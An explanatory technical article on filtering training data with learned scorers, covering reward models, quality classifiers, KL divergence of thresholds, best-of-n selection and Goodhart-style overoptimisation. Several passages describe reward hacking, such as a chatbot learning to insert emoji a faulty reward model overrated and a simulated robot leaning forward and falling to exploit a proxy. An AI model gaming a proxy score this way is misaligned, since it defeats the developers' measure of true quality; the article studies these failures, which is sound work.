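# Filtering training data with a learned scorer: why stricter thresholds can make outputs less natural

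## What does it mean to filter training data with a learned scorer?

Data filtering means choosing which of the available examples a machine-learning model will learn from. It matters a great deal for generative models, which produce text, images or speech, because they imitate whatever their training data contains, including its faults. There are also far too many examples for people to sort by hand. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a main source of text for language models, held around 250 billion pages at the time of *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). Developers therefore use a second model, the scorer, to give each example a number that should reflect its quality, and they train on the examples that score high enough.

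Mild filtering with a learned scorer usually helps. Strict filtering sometimes makes the trained model worse and can leave its outputs stylised, narrow or odd, even though it keeps only the highest-scoring items. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing what the scorer learned from and how its scores are used to keep or discard items.

### From candidates to a training set

Suppose a company wants to improve its chatbot by training it on the chatbot's own best replies. It collects 1,000 prompts (user requests) and has the chatbot write ten replies to each, giving a candidate pool of 10,000. A scorer assigns a number to each reply based on the reply and its prompt. The company keeps the top tenth, 1,000 replies, and continues training the chatbot on them so that similar replies become more likely. The fraction kept is the pass rate, q, which here is 0.1. A stricter threshold means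 a smaller q.

Researchers call these steps rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Lambert (2026) says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is among the most widely used and least documented methods for fitting language models to people's preferences, and that successful versions generate 10 to 30 or more replies per prompt. Filtering web pages follows the same steps, except that the candidates come from the web, there are no prompts, and the model usually learns from scratch.

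Albalak and colleagues divide every filtering method into a utility function, which assigns each item a number, and a selection mechanism, which is used to decide from that number whether to keep the item. Developers can change either one without changing the other.

### Where the score comes from

For chatbot replies the usual scorer is a reward model: a language model with an extra output that returns one number for a prompt and a reply. It learns from comparisons. Raters, human or AI, see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects their choices to scores:

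P(raters prefer y₁ to y₂, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). If one reply scores 2 and the other 1, the formula predicts that raters pick the first 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

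Such a model is a decent but imperfect guide to what raters prefer. The reward model in *RAFT* (2023), a method for fine-tuning a chatbot on its highest-scoring replies, agreed with the raters' choice in about 75% of held-out comparisons. Some of the disagreement is probably due to noise in the raters' own choices, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't show how much.

For web pages, developers more often train a quality classifier on two piles of documents, one of text they trust and one of ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the standard recipe. They convert each document into a list of 384 numbers (an embedding), fit a logistic regression that predicts which pile a document came from, and take the predicted probability of the trusted pile as the quality score. With piles of equal size and an ideal classifier, that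 score is

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x))

where the two p's are the probabilities of document x under each source. A high score therefore takes two things: the page must be typical of the trusted pile and untypical of the web. A page that is equally common in both gets 0.5, however good it is.

The labels in this recipe record only where a page came from, and nobody judges whether it is good, so the result depends heavily on the choice of trusted pile. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, used curated web pages, Wikipedia and books. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a testbed for comparing training sets, got its best results from instruction-and-answer data plus popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Using Wikipedia instead lowered the testbed's core benchmark score from 41.0 to 35.7.

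A large language model can also score pages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the scoring instructions from FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus of educational web pages. The model adds up points to a maximum of five. A page earns its third point if it suits educational use and introduces concepts from school curricula, and its fifth if it is outstanding for teaching. Scoring billions of pages this way would cost too much, so developers have the large model rate a sample and train a small model to predict the ratings. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a project on German web text, the large model rated 500,000 documents for coherence, information value and educational quality, and three small models learned to predict its ratings.

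The small model learns to copy a large model's scores, which are themselves a substitute for human judgement, and errors can enter at either step. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewording documents in the style of Wikipedia raised their "educational" score in all 26 subject domains. Human annotators who applied the same instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower, on average, than the large model did. They saw only the pages whose scores had changed most after rewording, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

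Some scorers are simpler, such as perplexity filters, which measure how surprising a text is to a language model trained on trusted writing. With billion-parameter models, *DataComp-LM* measured a core benchmark score of 27.5 without any such scorer, 28.6 with a language model as judge, 29.0 with a perplexity filter and 30.2 with a fast two-class classifier. These scores don't measure how the models' prose would read to a person.

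### Turning scores into a selection

A fixed threshold keeps every item whose score reaches a set value. *Repetition over Diversity*, for instance, requires an educational score of 3. A top-fraction rule instead sets the share of items to keep, so the cutoff score depends on the pool. Nait Saada and colleagues score a sample of the pool, estimate the distribution of scores, and use it to find the cutoff. For a given pool and scorer, the two rules can keep the same items, because some score always separates the top tenth of the 10,000 replies from the rest. They differ once the pool changes. If the new pool is bad, a top-tenth rule still keeps a tenth of it, but a fixed threshold may keep almost none.

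Best-of-n draws n replies for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In the chatbot example, n is 10, which again leaves 1,000 replies and a pass rate of one tenth.

A soft threshold adds chance to the decision to keep a page. For each web page, the GPT-3 developers drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter α = 9 and kept the page if the number exceeded one minus its score. A page with score s is therefore kept with probability (2 − s)^(−9). A page that scores 1 is always kept, while the chance is about 42% at 0.9, under 3% at 0.5, and roughly one in 500 at 0. The argument for this leniency is that no trusted collection contains every kind of good writing, so some low-scoring pages should be kept. A smaller α keeps more text. In *The Pile* (2021), an open text collection, α = 1 kept 59% of documents and α = 9 kept 6%. Its developers chose α = 3 because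 it gave them the amount of text they needed. In practice, thresholds can depend as much on the desired dataset size as on any finding about quality.

### One threshold for many prompts

Lambert gives a small example with five prompts and four replies to each. The entries are reward-model scores.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
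| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Best-of-4 keeps five replies, one per prompt. A single threshold of 0.7 also keeps five replies, but two of them answer prompt 3 and none answers prompt 5, so the threshold filters prompts as well as replies. In the extreme case of the larger example, all the replies to 100 prompts would outscore every reply to the other 900, and the training set would contain only replies to those 100.

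Part of the trouble is that a reward model's scores may not be comparable across prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) explains that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next, does not change how well the model fits its comparisons. A reply may therefore pass the threshold only because its prompt has a large constant. *RAFT* calls comparison across prompts "meaningless" for this reason and ranks replies within each prompt. That claim is too strong as a general rule. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows raters to compare replies to different prompts, and such comparisons would put the scores on a common scale.

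Even a perfectly calibrated scorer would remove many of the hard prompts, though, because the replies to them are worse. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a set of math solutions built by sampling answers from a model and keeping the correct ones. That set was missing more than half of the hardest questions, even though they were the largest group in the original data. Selecting for correctness is enough to explain this loss, without any scoring error.

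### How a stricter cut can do harm

The most obvious harm of a strict threshold is that it leaves too little data. If the company keeps the top 1% of its replies instead of the top 10%, it has only 100 examples left, and the chatbot may memorise them. Nait Saada and colleagues note the same problem with web text, where keeping a small enough fraction forces the developer to repeat data or overfit. A random cut of the same size would do similar damage, so the scorer isn't the cause. Lambert therefore suggests pairing each run on selected replies with a run on randomly chosen ones.

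Filtering can also reduce variety, even when every example it keeps is good. A thousand good replies can all have the same length, a cheerful opening and many bullet points, and a chatbot that learns from them will lose its other ways of answering. Filtering web text can remove whole kinds of writing. Albalak and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas scored higher.

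A scorer's mistakes can also narrow the filtered data. While developing *RAFT*, researchers used a reward model that wrongly gave high scores to replies with emoji and the # sign. They trained a chatbot on the top-scoring replies, and it soon began inserting both at random in its text. They caught the problem because the variety of the filtered data fell sharply.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports something similar for web pages. It examined the documents scored highest and lowest by a classifier trained with the *DataComp-LM* recipe. Many documents given a 100% probability of being high quality were nonsense, while well-formed news articles got 0%, perhaps because news was common in the web data and nearly absent from the trusted data. The paper argues for a rival filter and gives examples instead of an error rate, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. Its findings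 are also compatible with the recipe's good benchmark results, because a scorer can sort most of a pool well and still fail among the top-scoring documents, which are the only ones a strict threshold keeps.

A fair test of strictness has to hold the amount of training data fixed, or the effects of a data shortage could be mistaken for one of the other harms. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) built a 40-gigabyte training set at each of six filter settings, using more raw text for the stricter ones, and trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps on each. Average accuracy over 13 tasks still rose and then fell as the filter became stricter, which a shortage of data can't explain. Fair tests require more raw data as q shrinks. The chatbot company, for example, would have to generate 100,000 replies to end up with 1,000 after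 keeping only the top hundredth. These tests also can't distinguish loss of variety from scoring mistakes without a measure of variety and a separate measure of quality.

### Proxy score and true quality

The scorer produces a proxy score, which the developer filters on in the hope of improving true quality. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard warning about this. Lambert gives the popular wording in *Over Optimization*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gao attributes the fall in his accuracy curve to this law.

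Goodhart's law is an incomplete explanation, because a measure often stays useful for quite a while after it becomes a target. In *DataComp-LM*, keeping the top 10% of pages gave a core score of 41.0, against 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%, so stricter filtering was better over that range. Over-optimisation begins only when further selection on the proxy starts to lower true quality. That point is hard to find because nobody can observe true quality across a whole dataset. Experimenters instead use benchmark accuracy or a stronger "gold" scorer as a substitute, and they seldom ask people whether the outputs sound natural, meaning hard to tell from human work.

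A learned scorer's ratings track quality through most of a pool but stop tracking it near the top. The questions are why this happens, how strict a threshold must be before it matters, and why the damage so often appears as an odd style instead of ordinary bad work.

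## How much optimisation does a threshold apply?

A developer can optimise a chatbot's replies against a proxy score by keeping only the top 1%, by picking the best of 100 for each prompt, or by using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot step by step to raise its average score. It isn't obvious which method applies the most optimisation. Researchers usually compare them by how far each one moves the distribution of outputs from its starting point. For a threshold, that distance has a short, exact formula.

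### The distance a cut covers

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If items follow the distribution p before filtering and p′ afterwards, then

KL(p′ ‖ p) = the average of ln(p′(x) / p(x)) over items x drawn from p′

The divergence is the average, over the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each item's new probability to its old one. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

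A threshold with pass rate q gives every rejected item a probability of zero. The kept items used to make up a fraction q of the pool and now make up all of it, so the probability of each one grows by the same factor, 1/q. Every ratio in the average is therefore 1/q, and

KL = ln(1/q)

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a model that keeps generating replies until one reaches the threshold, which takes 1/q attempts on average. Keeping the top 10% moves the distribution by 2.3 nats, and each further tenfold cut adds another 2.3, so keeping the top 1% moves it by 4.6 and the top 0.1% by 6.9.

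Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed much the same quantity as a general measure of optimisation in the blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm. An item exactly on the threshold gets ln(1/q) by this measure.

The quality of the scorer doesn't enter the formula. A top-10% cut moves the pool by 2.3 nats whether the scorer is excellent or useless, because KL divergence measures how hard the developer selects and ignores what the selection favours. The formula does require the content of an item to settle whether it stays. Deleting nine-tenths of the pool at random leaves the distribution where it was. Soft thresholds fall in between. If item x survives with probability w(x), and q is the average of w over the pool, the same calculation gives

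KL = ln(1/q) − the average of ln(1/w(x)) over kept items

With a hard cut, every kept item has w = 1, so the second term vanishes. With random deletion, w equals q for every item, so the two terms cancel. The GPT-3 developers' soft rule therefore shifted the distribution of their web text less than a hard cut keeping the same number of pages would have.

Part of the shift can also come from a change in the mix of prompts. In Lambert's table, the threshold of 0.7 kept 5 of the 20 replies, a shift of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Of this, 0.28 nats, or a fifth, came from the change in how many replies each prompt contributed. The other 1.11 nats came from selecting higher-scoring replies to the prompts that remained.

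### Best-of-n moves less than a cut at one in n

Best-of-n keeps one reply in n, so ln n nats would be a natural guess. The standard formula gives less:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To find how far the best of n replies diverges from a single random draw, we can give each reply a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the model's possible replies that score lower. All n draws rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while a single random draw's rank has density 1. The divergence is the average, over winners, of the log of the ratio of these densities, which is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n among winners, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. That is 1.4 nats at n = 10, 1.8 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

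The figure is lower than ln n because best-of-n sets no minimum score. The best of ten weak draws is still selected, and about 35% of best-of-10 winners fall outside the model's top tenth. Beirami and colleagues calculate the effect on scores. A reply from the top 10% outscores a fresh random reply 95% of the time, compared with 91% for a best-of-10 winner, so the threshold produces higher scores from the same number of candidates, but it also moves the distribution further. A threshold loosened until it moves the distribution by only 1.4 nats, as best-of-10 does, keeps the top 25%, and its replies outscore a random one only 88% of the time.

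They also show that the best-of-n formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time. That shifts the output distribution by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula also overestimates the shift for prompts with one obvious answer, such as a request for the capital of France. For long replies, where the same text almost never comes up twice, it is close to exact.

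### Three mild rounds can equal one severe cut

Suppose the chatbot company trains on its top 10% of replies and the chatbot learns to reproduce their distribution exactly. The top 10% of its new replies, under the same scorer, then corresponds to the top 1% of the original distribution, and a third round reaches the top 0.1%. Because the pass rates multiply, their logarithms add, so three rounds of 2.3 nats each total 6.9 nats.

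Repeated filtering also requires far fewer candidates than a single strict cut. To end each round with 1,000 replies, the company generates 10,000 candidates three times, or 30,000 in total. A single cut at 0.1% would need a million. A developer who would never have set a threshold that strict can reach the same level of selection over several rounds without noticing.

Best-of-n compounds in the same way. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) introduce *BOND*, a method for training a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs. They note that applying best-of-n twice is the same as applying best-of-n² once to the original distribution. They use this by repeating a small step such as best-of-2, because a large n takes a lot of computation and eventually causes over-optimisation. Ten rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. However, the total distance is more than the sum of the distances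 for each round. Three rounds of best-of-10 amount to best-of-1,000, at 5.9 nats, although each round measures only 1.4. Checking each round only against the previous model will therefore underestimate the total.

Real models don't fit their training data perfectly, so these equalities are reference points, and actual runs can fall short of them or deviate in other ways.

### The 2022 experiment

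This arithmetic doesn't show how many nats of optimisation a developer can apply before true quality starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment on that question. (Gao also ran the 2021 test of six filter settings.) Having people judge true quality at every step would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. For each of 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies, the gold model labelled the reply it scored higher as the better one. The researchers then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They used each proxy to pick replies by best-of-n and checked the gold scores of the replies it picked.

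As n grew, proxy scores kept climbing, while gold scores rose and then fell. Averaged over many prompts, the gold curve fitted

R = d(a − b·d), with d = √KL

Here R is the gain in gold score over unselected replies, a sets how fast the gain builds at first, and b sets how fast it erodes. The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain is at its maximum for this scorer, a²/(4b). At d = a/b the gain is back to zero, and beyond that point the selected replies are worse than random ones. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, doubling d quadruples the divergence.

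The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted those results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing results, because a two-parameter curve can fit a lot of data after the fact.

Results for single prompts are much noisier than the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy picked "A sponge". At n = 100, the winner was a reply about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34, compared with 0.48. At n = 30,000, the winner was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Most people would still prefer the sponge, but the experiment can't detect this because it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

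As the proxy scorer got larger, b shrank smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count, and the peak rose. More comparison data also helped, though less predictably. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training once on 8,000 different ones did. The size of the chatbot seemed to matter much less. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the limit on strictness depends mostly on the scorer, although two sizes are weak evidence.

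The same rise and fall appears with other training methods and another judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the limit on KL was loose, they often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. However, the largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three training objectives.

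### From best-of-n to thresholds

Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n and reinforcement learning and did not test thresholds on a training set. Applying their curve to a threshold is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because best-of-n and a threshold both reweight the same candidates by rank. Matching the two formulas gives this conversion:

| Pass rate of the threshold | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n with about the same KL |
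|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 | n = 10 |
| 10% | 2.3 | n = 26 |
| 1% | 4.6 | n = 270 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | n = 2,700 |

If the curve carries over and true quality peaks at the top 1%, keeping the top 10% would capture 91% of the maximum gain, and keeping the top 0.01% would capture 83%. The gain would reach zero at four times the peak's KL divergence, which here means keeping one example in a hundred million. If a poor scorer puts the peak at the top 10%, the gain would reach zero at the top 0.01%. In the *DataComp-LM* comparison, benchmark scores rose as the threshold tightened from the top 20% to the top 10%. That range covers only 1.6 to 2.3 nats, so the result is consistent with either peak.

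These numbers are only a rough guide, because equal KL divergence doesn't guarantee equal over-optimisation. In the 2022 experiment, reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R = d(a − b·ln d), and needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the replies and to make them worse. The researchers conclude that KL is a poor way to compare different methods. Thresholds and best-of-n are more alike, but they still select different shares of the highest-scoring replies. At 2.3 nats, about 23% of best-of-26 winners come from the model's top 1%, against 10% of the replies that pass a top-tenth threshold. If a scorer's worst mistakes are among its very highest scores, best-of-n will reach them sooner, and the 2022 best-of-n curve would overstate the harm from a threshold at the same KL.

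The experiment scored the selected replies and did not train a new model on them. Web filtering also starts from different candidates and often uses a different kind of scorer. The general shape of the curve seems likely to stay the same despite these differences, but the peak will probably move, so a developer would have to measure where it is.

### A ceiling that depends on the scorer's data

The 2022 experiment found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, approach that question through theory:

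gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence in nats and M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy. σ is the standard deviation of true quality across replies, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt.

The minimum appears because selection is limited both by how far it moves the distribution and by how much information the data contain. When quality follows a bell curve, moving the distribution by K nats can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), even if the selector knows the true quality of every reply. The information is limited because M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and in this model the data carry no information about any other reply. Selection can therefore do no better than finding the best of about 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve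 grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

With M fixed, the gain given by the formula rises as √K until K = ln(1 + 2pM), then stays flat. The formula has no term that could make the gain fall. Aouad and colleagues warn that pushing K much past ln(pM) risks over-optimisation, but the case for an actual fall rests on the 2022 results and the general argument about imperfect proxies. The two laws are compatible because the 2022 curve tracks one particular scorer as selection gets stricter, while the 2026 formula is a ceiling on what any use of the same comparisons could achieve. An ideal selector would use only as much of its KL allowance as was useful, whereas a threshold moves the pool by ln(1/q) even if the scorer provides no further information.

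The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each of the 128 test prompts had 8,192 replies, enough for best-of-n up to about 8 nats. The researchers recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached at any n and fitted these peaks against √(ln M). The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well with clean labels and marginally better with noisy ones, so the square-root form is less certain than the finding that the peak grows slowly with M. The fits use only the peaks, so they test how high the gold score rises but not how it falls afterwards.

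At small KL, the formula agrees with the 2022 curve, where the gain is initially proportional to √KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives a related limit for quality scores that run from 0 to a fixed maximum: the gain can't exceed that maximum times √(K/2). Above 2 nats (a pass rate below about 13.5%), this limit is larger than the maximum score, so it no longer constrains the gain. For strict thresholds, the constraint on data is more useful.

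Substituting ln(1/q) for K puts the start of the plateau at q = 1/(1 + 2pM). By this formula, a developer with twice as many comparisons could roughly halve the pass rate before extra strictness became useless. But the matching guarantee of what a selector can achieve contains √M where the ceiling contains M, so under the guarantee, halving the pass rate takes four times the data. Because of this difference, and because nobody knows p for a real scorer, the formula can't set a threshold. It does show fairly clearly that the returns from more comparisons grow slowly. When the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

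### How a filter differs from reinforcement learning

A filter selects from a fixed pool, so it can't add anything the pool lacks, and there is a limit to how much it can amplify what is there. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studies a filter that ranks human demonstrations by a proxy score and imitates only the top fraction q. Under this filter, an action can become at most 1/q times as likely as it was among the demonstrations. If one reply in 1,000 contains a flaw that the scorer overrates, keeping the top 10% can raise the rate to at most one in 100, while keeping the top 0.1% could leave only flawed replies.

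Reinforcement learning changes the pool of replies during training. The model writes replies, the scorer rates them, an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the next batch comes from the updated model. A kind of reply that was too rare to matter at first can become common enough to be reinforced further. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching close to the starting model, with KL growing like ln n. Under reinforcement learning, they found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps unless they added a KL penalty, which mostly acted like early stopping.

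Thresholds and reinforcement learning also differ in how much the size of a scoring error matters. The ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so a reply with an absurdly high score gets an absurdly large boost. With a threshold, only passing matters, so a score of 1,000 counts for no more than a score just above the cutoff. Best-of-n likewise depends only on rank, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it harder to exploit. They also show that best-of-n is itself the ideal solution to a reinforcement-learning problem with a reward that is essentially the logarithm of a reply's rank. The difference between methods therefore depends more on how they use the scores and whether the pool of replies changes than on whether they are called reinforcement learning.

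Carey compared reinforcement learning with imitating filtered human play on three simulated games with deliberately faulty proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel and stay upright. Reinforcement learning got high proxy scores but did poorly at the real aim in all three games, and the robot learned to lean forward and fall over. Imitating only the top-scoring human play did better than reinforcement learning in every game. Compared with imitating all the human play, this filtering clearly helped only in the hopping game, at a pass rate of 1%, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

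The 1/q limit applies to the filtered data, but a model trained on that data only approximates it and can generalise beyond it. A chatbot trained on a thousand replies with two or three bullet points each may start writing replies with ten, which the scorer never evaluated. The closest evidence comes from preference training, where the data are also fixed in advance. Rafailov and colleagues found that how much a trained model favoured a reply was often correlated with the reply's length, more strongly in smaller models, which suggests that models with limited capacity extrapolate along simple features. The effect may well be weaker after filtering, because preference training also pushes a model away from rejected replies, while imitating a filtered set does not.

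## Why does a stricter threshold select the scorer's errors?

Every learned scorer overrates some items and underrates others. An overrated item is more likely to pass a threshold than an accurately scored item of the same quality, so overrated items make up a larger share of the kept items than of the pool, and that share grows as the threshold rises. Some kinds of error only reduce the benefit of filtering, but others make the kept items worse as the threshold gets stricter.

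### Ordinary noise shrinks the gain

Suppose each score is the sum of an item's true quality and some random noise, which averages zero and has nothing to do with quality. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the items with score s have an average quality of

m + (s − m) · V_quality / (V_quality + V_noise)

Here m is the mean quality of the pool, and the two V's are the variances of quality and noise. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so items that score 4 points above average are only 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are noise.

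The next table applies the formula to a pool in which quality and noise both have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Items kept | Mean score | Mean quality | Correlation of score and quality among kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

Quality rises at every step, even though the gap between score and quality widens. As the last column shows, the score hardly predicts quality among the kept items, so a developer who inspected only those items might wrongly conclude that the filter had stopped working. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that under normal noise the correlation between score and quality among kept items goes to zero as the threshold rises, though very slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and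 Benign Goodhart's law*, call this situation benign because quality keeps improving. They also show that if quality and error are correlated but jointly normal, the quality of the kept items still rises without limit as long as quality varies more than the error does.

Gao and colleagues derived the same regression formula and saw that it couldn't explain their results. With this kind of noise, quality always rises with the score, but their gold scores rose and then fell.

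### Which kinds of Goodhart effect a filter can cause

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) classify proxy failures by mechanism. In their basic model, a regulator allows everything above a threshold on some metric, as a data filter does. They call the shortfall in the table regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable for any inexact metric.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the usual relation between metric and goal no longer holds. The metric may rest on a simplified relation learned from ordinary cases, or the relation itself may change past some point. For example, a wind gauge can read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the damage is greater than the reading would normally indicate.

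The causal type of Goodhart's law requires someone to intervene in the system, and the adversarial type requires someone to game the metric. Filtering a fixed pool involves neither, although the adversarial type would apply if web authors wrote pages to pass a known filter.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their gold scores to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn that more length is always better, and selection then favours answers far longer than any in that data. This explanation fits their finding that gold scores fell more slowly with larger proxy reward models, which may have learned the relation more robustly, but they didn't test it directly.

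### When huge errors are more common than great quality

Even noise that is independent of quality can cause a decline if large errors are common enough. The simplest case has only two kinds of item, bad ones with quality 0 and good ones with quality 1. A bad item needs an error of s to reach score s, and a good one needs s − 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the score s multiplies the odds that an item is good by the density of the noise at s − 1 divided by its density at s. The multiplier depends heavily on the shape of the noise:

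| Density of the noise at large x | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, proportional to e^(−x²/2) | 4.5 | 90 | 13,000 |
| Exponential, proportional to e^(−x) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, proportional to x^(−4) | 16 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Under normal noise, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that an item scoring 10 is almost certainly good. Under exponential noise, higher scores eventually stop adding evidence, so quality levels off. Under the power law, errors of 9 and 10 are nearly equally common, so an extreme score is weak evidence of quality. In that case, if 10% of the pool is good, 64% of the items scoring 2 are good, compared with 21% at 5 and 14% at 10.

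*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general version for a hard threshold. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The theorem requires a slightly stronger property: when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous. If an error with this property is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the mean quality of the kept items returns to the pool's average as the threshold rises. The strictest filter then does no better than random selection, so if any milder filter does better, mean quality must peak at an intermediate threshold.

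A companion theorem shows that if errors have light tails, as normal errors do, and quality has no upper limit, the mean quality of the kept items grows without limit as the threshold rises. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for independent noise, average quality never falls as the score rises if the noise is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Normal and exponential noise are both log-concave. For any other independent noise, some mix of good and bad items makes average quality fall over part of the score range.

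Heavy-tailed errors may not have caused the decline in the 2022 experiment. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 chatbot replies looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random strings, but the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. This evidence is limited because it covers only two models and measures their scores rather than their errors, which nobody could observe. Kwa and colleagues think errors that depend on quality caused the decline, but they allow for other explanations, including that the reward models in the 2022 experiment did have heavy-tailed errors.

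Limiting a scorer's output to numbers between 0 and 1 doesn't keep a stricter threshold from selecting its errors. A threshold uses only the order of the scores, so squeezing them into a narrow range selects the same items as before.

### When the error depends on the item

In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a slight dependence of the scorer's error on quality is enough to make a strict threshold select errors. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer is exactly right about items whose quality is below −1 or above 1, and adds normal noise with variance 4 to the rest. The noise averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. Yet as the threshold rises, the mean quality of the kept items approaches zero, the pool's average. Items scored without noise pass a threshold of 4 only if their quality is at least 4, and such items are extremely rare.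 Middling items pass more than 500 times as often because noise raises their scores.

Gui and colleagues generalise this to normal errors whose variance depends on quality. The most extreme scores then come from the quality level where the variance is largest, so if the errors vary most for bad items, strict selection does worse than random selection. In their simulations of this case, selected quality clearly rose and then fell under best-of-n in four of six settings, and in one of those four the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which selected quality falls without limit as the threshold gets stricter. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every quality level, but its tail is heaviest for the worst items.

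These constructions are extreme, and a real pool is more likely to contain a particular kind of item that the scorer overrates.

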